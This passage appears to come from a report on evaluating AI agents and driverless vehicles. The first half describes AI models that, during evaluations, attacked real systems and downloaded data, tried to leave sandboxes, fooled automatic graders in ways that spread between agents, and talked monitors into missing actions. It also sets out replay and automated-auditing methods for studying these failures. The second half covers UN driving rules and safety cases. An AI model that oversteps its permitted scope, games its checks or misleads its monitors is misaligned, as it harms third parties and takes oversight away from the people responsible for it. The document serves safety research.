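| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company and downloaded user data | Real, but included in the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name |
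| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task was impossible. It tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command, so it had no working fallback. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other routes and found somebody else's computer.

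Anthropic's first search for incidents, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic published its first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed that the real targets they attacked were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reading of the evidence.

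Much of the evidence for the new explanation came from replays:

1. Researchers cut a transcript just before a harmful action.
2. They changed one thing, for example by adding evidence that the target was real.
3. The model continued from there many times, with another model inventing the tools' responses where the replay ran for several turns.
4. A grading model counted how often the agent went ahead.

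At the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, added evidence led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

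Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. It engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. A tester who varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of these messages.

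Replays can also show when a good result was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

One weakness of the method is that the transcript already contains misbehaviour, which the model may continue. A newer model tested this way also starts from decisions it might never have made. Results from one transcript may not carry over to another. For example, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Mythos 5 incident but in almost none of the replays of the research model's transcript.

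Developers can also replay ordinary work by taking a sample of real sessions, removing private information and the old model's last response, and letting a new model continue. The requests are then real, and common tasks appear in realistic proportions. But the recording contains no tool responses to new actions, so somebody has to simulate them. A sample of ordinary sessions will also contain few dangerous situations.

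### What the test plan left out

Anthropic concluded that its pre-release tests had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no intended solution within its scope. As in the San Francisco blackout, each condition was easy to imagine, but nobody had tested the combination.

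The tests had also failed to distinguish between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and the other without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

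Anthropic has since added impossible tasks with mixed signals to its standard tests, and is adapting them to include runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents. The incidents suggest that a test plan should also include:

- tasks in which the permitted systems are stated at the start, repeated later or never stated;
- a check, before and during each run, that the environment is as isolated as the prompt claims;
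- an abort command that testers have tried themselves;
- a monitor that judges actions without reading the agent's reasoning.

The last item matters because a persuasive agent can mislead its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. On the isolation check, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced new practices for outside evaluators and detection of unexpected internet access.

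Agents also took unsanctioned actions in tests where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given them internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests under permissive conditions to find out what models can do, and that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) says the activity had by then been going on for three days, and counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not sure how far the agents had thought the situation was fictional.

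The problem also arose outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes agents that exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and their effects minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a message claiming that it might have information about a homicide.

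Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. This protects outsiders but makes testers rely more on simulations.

### Automated auditing

Writing a simulated world by hand is slow, and an agent may try something its author did not prepare for. In *automated auditing*, one model builds the world while another acts in it. Anthropic has an internal system for this and has released a simpler public version called Petri. The pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) lists the main written parts of such an audit: seed instructions, a prompt for the auditor and a prompt for a judge. They fit together as follows:

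1. A person writes a seed instruction, such as "give the agent a task it cannot finish without leaving its permitted area".
2. The auditor model turns this into a situation and plays the user and the tools, inventing files, messages and results as the agent acts.
3. The judge model reads the transcript and scores the agent's behaviour.

This works well for open text because the auditor can respond to almost anything the agent does. It resembles the novelty trials with Monopoly, but the evaluator doesn't have to program each surprise.

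After the incidents, Anthropic built several audits based on them. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent took a severely harmful action during an impossible capture-the-flag task, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox (the isolated area it was supposed to stay in) during other programming work.

| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag task | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
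|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across these audits, but in the company's figures Sonnet 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A model's good score on one audit is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

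A further audit imitated parts of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. That could mean only that the audit was too weak to provoke it, but Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its grading, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. Testers of any system can likewise confirm that a test catches a model known to be bad before relying on the test to clear a good one.

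### When the agent is right that it is in a test

In every capture-the-flag run with severe harm, the agent had written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 claimed that the whole environment was simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people and organisations as bots or actors. The agents were right, since the auditor had invented everything, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the percentages hard to interpret. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

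It helps to measure separately how often an agent decides that a setting is fake and what it does next. If an agent treats 90% of simulated tasks as fake and causes harm in 90% of those and in none of the rest, the test will show harm in 81% of runs. If the agent mistakes only 1% of similar real settings for simulations and then acts the same way, the rate in use will be 0.9%. The test correctly identifies a dangerous habit, but its result is ninety times too high as a forecast of harm in use.

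Nobody has measured that 1% well, and it may be higher in long runs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 its tool results one at a time, it judged 79% to come from real systems, but during the incident its reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this, because models practise largely in simulations and may assume they are in one when unsure.

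More realistic simulations would reduce the problem, but the auditor's messages can still reveal that it is a test because they read like a model's writing. Realism is also only a partial remedy, because an agent that behaves well only when convinced that its surroundings are real could behave badly in real use if it mistakes the situation for a test.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

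A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. If no test request produced a certain kind of harm, the zero-failure formula gives only a weak limit on the rate of that harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use more of the information in each test. For every request, they estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model would show the behaviour if it answered that request again. A request can have a p of one in a million even though its test response was harmless.

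They then study how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. *Extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the upper tails of many distributions have a simple shape. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Fitting this line to the highest scores and extending it gives a forecast for many more requests.

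The straight line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is typically one in 100 million among 100 requests and one in a million among 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of three-quarters, and the forecast continues the pattern:

| Requests | Exponent | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
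| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Small errors in the line grow quickly. A slope estimated from the ten highest scores could easily be wrong by a third, which in this example would put the forecast for a million requests anywhere between about one in 2,400 and one in 80. Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with larger samples and could predict the appearance of several harmful behaviours at up to a thousand times the number of requests tested. For a test of a few thousand requests, that extends the forecast only to millions.

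The method is also harder to use on agents. A tester can calculate a tiny p for a fixed piece of text directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but would have to repeat a 20-hour run very many times to estimate p for an action at the end of it. The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so a thousand correctly configured exercises would have given testers no information about the misconfigured one.

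### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests involve one agent, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 shared mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 in just under an hour when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and 27 minutes later the grader had marked the remaining 34 as solved. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs and warning others. They could not stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

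This was a case study of an outbreak, so it cannot show how much each agent's behaviour depended on the others. Testers could measure that by comparing agents that have seen a teammate cheat with agents that have not. In a hypothetical test on networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour might cheat, compared with 2% of the rest.

Suppose each of 256 agents independently has a 2% chance of cheating. A single-agent test would measure roughly that rate, and the model might pass, but the chance that at least one of the 256 cheats is more than 99%. Whether cheating then spreads depends on the network. If each cheat is visible to three honest neighbours and each copies it with a probability of 44%, one cheat leads to 1.3 more on average, and cheating keeps spreading until it runs out of honest agents. With two such neighbours, the average is 0.9 and the outbreak tends to die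 out. Because the agents are identical in both cases, testing one agent could not distinguish the two groups.

Adding copies of the same model as supervisors may not help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one instance goes wrong, others are likely to go wrong too, so monitors should be different models, ideally from different families. Group tests also need to vary who can see whose work and what happens to an agent that reports a problem. A test with 256 agents may still be a poor guide to the behavior of much larger groups. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale.

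### What coverage could mean for an agent

One proposal is to cover the conditions that put pressure on an agent and let an auditor choose the wording. A tester could vary whether the task is possible, whether the scope is stated at the start, repeated or missing, whether clues suggest a real, simulated or mixed setting, whether the run is short or long, and whether the agent works alone. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, which would include the one Anthropic had not anticipated. If each combination were run 150 times and each long run lasted ten hours, the 36 combinations with long runs would take 54,000 hours, or a little over two days on a thousand computers.

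The objection is that these conditions are obvious only because the incidents have happened. Each of the 72 boxes also contains an unlimited number of texts. Three extra turns greatly changed the effect of a reminder, so there is little reason to expect an agent to treat all the texts in a box alike.

Testers could instead aim to cover kinds of failure. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue that concrete cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, give evaluators something definite to measure. A list of kinds of failure is shorter than a list of situations, and testers can write it without predicting the next unanticipated situation. They could also sort the failures in their transcripts by kind and use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how often new kinds will appear.

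But Anthropic did not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It had already described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, so both would have been marked as covered on such a list. Its tests missed how severe these problems could become in a setting nobody had tried.

Coverage could also mean the share of real use that the tests represent, which testers can approximate by replaying past sessions. This measure weights tasks by how often they occur, and testers can repeat it as use changes. But it gives almost no weight to a rare setting where an agent could do great harm, and before release there are no sessions with the new model to sample.

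The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* doubts that any pre-release test should be the main safeguard. It notes that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, and recommends staged deployment and live monitoring. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of that model. The longest run in the four incidents lasted about 34 hours, longer than that review.

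## Deciding that the evidence is enough

No single kind of test is enough to decide whether to release a system. For driverless vehicles, authorities increasingly accept a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes the argument, and the authority examines it, runs its own tests to check parts of it, and keeps collecting evidence after the vehicles enter service.

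### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts that share a technical basis but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the members that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, whose members each decide whether to put it into domestic law.

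Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the member countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.

The rules require:

- an audited *safety management system*, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life;
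- a safety case for the automated driving feature;
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, with evidence that the simulator is credible;
- monitoring in service, with reports of serious events to the authority.

The regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) contain few numerical thresholds. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

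The overall standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept and does not presume that any method of comparison is better than another. One company could compare its vehicle with a simulated driver who reacts in one second, another could check its vehicle against a list of careful behaviours, and the authority would have to judge both.

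### What the clauses on scenarios leave open

Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of the Regulation (5.3.2.14 in the template) comes closest to a coverage requirement. It requires the manufacturer to describe how it selects scenarios "to cover the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the system will encounter, as quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. An annex helps with listing these situations. It describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, although some experts wondered whether a system should have to respond to insects (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)).

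The clause requires an explanation rather than a percentage, and most of the judgement is in deciding what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". One assessor could call the San Francisco jam foreseeable because city officials had long asked about such emergencies. Another might accept that Waymo could not reasonably have foreseen the backlog of requests. Manufacturers do not have to cover truly unforeseeable situations with scenarios, and the rules address these mainly through fallbacks and monitoring.

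In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on this clause that would have the manufacturer explain its choice of scenarios and justify the total number. The word "sufficient" would apply only to tests of the fallback. The Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). There is a good reason to remove them, since traffic rarely meets the assumptions behind such methods. But without them, an assessor who thinks 500 scenarios are too few has no common standard to cite.

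The authority's own tests could make up for some of this. Another Commission proposal would let assessors choose situations inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). SAE, an engineers' association, proposed letting authorities also request tests of situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). This would bring in people who do not share the developers' assumptions. However, the manufacturer and the authority would agree the test protocols beforehand, so the situations would not be a surprise.

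The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but guidance cannot add obligations. Regulators have already begun a second phase of work on the rules themselves. Documents from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a Commission proposal that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The UK asked what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive. Both concern problems that the blackout exposed. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

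### Other standards for release

ISO 21448, the standard that sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, is more explicit about the release decision. The developer sets an *acceptance criterion*, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, and a *validation target*, such as a distance to drive without a harmful event. After an assessment, the developer recommends accepting the release, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. This reasoning is easier to check than a general comparison with a careful driver, but the developer still chooses the numbers.

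UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, is about the safety case. It contains long lists of topics the case must address and of mistakes developers often make in safety cases, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving. A team could use ISO 21448 to look for unknown hazards and UL 4600 to check whether its safety case has left anything out.

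American military testers received a guidebook in September 2025, but the binding policy for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and further tests after any change to the system. An enemy looks for situations that the designers missed, so a fixed list of scenarios is even less adequate for weapons than for road vehicles.

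China is moving towards more prescriptive rules, with set test scenarios. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN template and add more detailed provisions.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on roadworks, remote assistance and dealing with emergency crews.

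### The case for fixed tests and the case for argued safety

Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a fixed test, a regulator can use it to compare several companies, and a company cannot explain away a failure with a well-written document. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". Independent evaluation matters especially in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates them once they are on the road.

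Aviation provides a precedent in the British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

The main weakness of fixed tests is that developers know them in advance. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Even honest developers will tune their systems to the published scenarios. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, described a plan to test each system in simulation on all relevant scenarios from a database, and expected that a system tested with sufficient coverage would also react well in unknown scenarios. The autopilots that passed hard merges and failed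 easier ones make this expectation doubtful. UN regulators have since turned from a shared database towards a tool for exchanging information that helps people write scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*).

Results from fixed tests also don't provide an estimate of risk. A French government paper, DGITM (2023), notes that authorities may choose scenarios because they are typical, critical or familiar from driving lessons, regardless of how often they occur. A vehicle that passes 99 of 100 such scenarios could still fail often on the road if the one it failed happens every day.

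A safety case can include frequency, updates, staffing and conditions on one route. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) argues, for example, that nobody should approve a vehicle for Milton Keynes if its developers have tested it only in Greenwich and Coventry. This is a strong argument against relying on one national test, but it also applies to the UN system, in which one country recognises another's approval.

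Fixed tests and safety cases work best together. A short set of fixed tests can set a minimum that every system must pass without exception, and the safety case can cover everything else. *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (2024) similarly proposes using scored tests as one part of a safety case.

### A worked decision: six hospital shuttles

Suppose a town wants to run six driverless shuttles on a loop between its railway station and its hospital, each covering 240 km a day. The operator wants to claim that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. At the American injury rate, the zero-failure formula requires about 6.3 million km without an injury, which would take this fleet 12 years, so the operator has to build its case from other evidence.

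| Evidence | Gap it fills | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Covered list of situations | Known situations that nobody tested | The list lacks a factor |
| Search that stops finding new kinds of failure | Combinations that nobody thought of | The simulator cannot produce the failure |
| Estimate of unseen types | How often surprises will still occur | The route or the season changes |
| Tested fallback | What the shuttle does in a surprise | The shuttle does not notice the problem |
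| Limited release with triggers | Errors in all the other evidence | The first warning is an injury |

The operator's engineers list ten factors with four values each. Two of the factors concern the fleet: how many shuttles have stopped at once, and how long a remote assistant takes to answer. They run simulations that cover every pair of values from different factors, as well as all 1,024 combinations of values for the five factors that seem most dangerous together. They then repeat 60 of the tests on the actual route at night.

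Next, an adaptive search finds nine kinds of failure. The engineers fix them and run the search again, because the fixes have changed the software. The second search finds no new kinds in 200,000 runs. An adaptive search does not directly estimate how likely a failure is, so the engineers add 30,000 runs drawn at random from their model of the route. These produce no new kinds of failure, so the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 runs drawn this way would produce one.

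The shuttles then drive the route for 100 days with an attendant on board who can take over. On 12 days, they meet a type of situation that occurs on no other day. If each day counts as one observation, the estimated chance of meeting a new type the next day is 12%, or about 44 such days a year if the rate stays the same, so the operator can't claim that the surprises are over. On two days, the attendant has to correct a kind of failure that appears on no other day. The estimated chance of a new kind of failure is therefore 2% per day, or about seven days a year, but this rests on only two cases, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

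These failures make the fallback important. When a shuttle cannot continue, it should pull into one of several surveyed stopping places, leave room for ambulances and call an assistant. The engineers stage 300 such stops for various reasons, and all succeed, so they can be 95% confident that the fallback fails at most 1% of the time in similar conditions. They also stop all six shuttles at once, with the assistants unreachable and an ambulance trying to get through.

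If all seven new failures a year triggered the fallback, an uncontrolled failure would occur only about once in 14 years. But in ten of the 50 interventions the attendants recorded, the shuttle had not detected a problem. If a fifth of new failures go undetected, there will be about 1.5 uncontrolled failures a year, roughly 20 times as many. Some will be harmless, but the fallback tests provide no evidence about the undetected failures, because the fallback never starts.

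The evidence is therefore enough to justify carrying passengers with attendants on board, but not removing the attendants. The operator could remove them after, for example, 150 interventions in a row in which the shuttle had recognised the problem itself. That would give 95% confidence that it misses no more than 2% of such problems. At the earlier rate, collecting 150 interventions would take 300 days. If the shuttle improves, interventions will become rarer and collecting them will take longer, so the engineers would need to stage some of the problems on a track.

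### Triggers for withdrawal

Once the shuttles meet this condition, the operator could run two of them without attendants for 90 days, in daylight only, and publish in advance what would end or restrict the service:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A shuttle contributes to an injury | All driverless trips stop until an outside investigator reports |
| A shuttle delays an ambulance by more than a minute | All driverless trips stop until engineers have repaired and retested the cause |
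| Assistants take more than 30 seconds to answer on average | The control room withdraws shuttles until the wait falls |
| Four or more unexplained emergency stops in 30 days | Attendants return |
| A software update changes how the shuttle drives | Engineers repeat the search and fallback tests, and attendants return meanwhile |

The threshold of four stops is a compromise. Suppose the safety case predicts 1.5 unexplained stops a month and that they occur independently. Even if the prediction is right, four or more will occur in about 7% of months. If the true rate is three times as high, there is a 66% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month and an 88% chance of reaching it within two. A threshold of two would catch the problem sooner, but it would also bring the attendants back in 44% of months when the prediction is right, and managers might start to ignore it.

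Somebody also needs the authority to act on triggers quickly. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo took nearly an hour to act. An automatic limit on the number of vehicles doesn't depend on a manager recognising an emergency. An order to withdraw must not leave shuttles stranded in the road, so the operator has to rehearse the withdrawal too. Updates need their own trigger because a repair can fail or affect something else, as Waymo's recalls showed.

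Even so, one omission could undermine several parts of the case. Suppose a medical helicopter lands beside the hospital about twice a year and the police close the road. If the engineers did not list this, they will not have put it in the simulator either, so the search cannot find it. A 100-day trial has a 58% chance of including no landing. One of the surveyed stopping places might be inside the landing area. An assessor should therefore ask which parts of the evidence rest on the same assumptions, and have people from outside the company, such as hospital staff, review the list.

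### Positive trust balance

Many developers aim for a *positive risk balance*, meaning that their vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. The shuttle operator cannot know at release whether its vehicles will achieve this. In their 2020 paper on *positive trust balance*, Koopman and Michael Wagner propose permitting release despite this uncertainty, based on a feasible amount of testing, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from operation. The developer may start with less statistical confidence than traditional methods require, but must accept stricter monitoring in return.

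The monitoring uses *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The indicator for the claim that the shuttle recognises its own problems would be the share of problems it missed. If that share rises above 2%, the claim is false, and the operator has to act even if nobody has been hurt.

The public bears the remaining uncertainty. Passengers can choose another bus, but a pedestrian crossing outside the hospital has not agreed to take part. Patients there may also be slower and frailer than average, so a low overall injury rate could hide a risk concentrated on them. Koopman and Widen have warned about this kind of unfairness.

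A limited release reduces this exposure but does not remove it. Two shuttles cover 43,200 km in 90 days. If they injured people ten times as often as human drivers, the chance of at least one injury in that time would be about 19%. At the same rate, all six shuttles would cause about 2.5 injuries in a year. A trial without injuries is weak grounds for expansion, since even shuttles this dangerous would have an 81% chance of completing one. The operator therefore needs indicators that give a warning before anyone is hurt.

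Such indicators exist but are imprecise. A Commission document from October 2026 describes a test on records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs). Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. If it were used to compare one example of each, the crash would rank as riskier about 88% of the time. But crashes are so rare that most warnings would still be false. If an indicator flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal trips, and one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, it will produce about 25,000 false warnings for every crash it flags. Because the records are of human drivers, they also may not show how a machine behaves before its own kinds of crash.

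Refusing every release until the evidence is conclusive would also do harm. Human drivers would continue to hurt people, and some evidence can come only from operation. This argument is weaker for the hospital shuttle if the alternative is a conventional bus with a good safety record. It also doesn't justify removing the attendants early, because shuttles with attendants collect much of the same evidence at less risk to the public.

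Safety culture is the hardest part of positive trust balance to verify, especially when the company that profits from the service also judges whether its own indicators are acceptable. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, along with reports of crashes, distance driven and any use of remote assistance. The town could make these reports a condition of the shuttles' permit and give an outside assessor the power to suspend the service.
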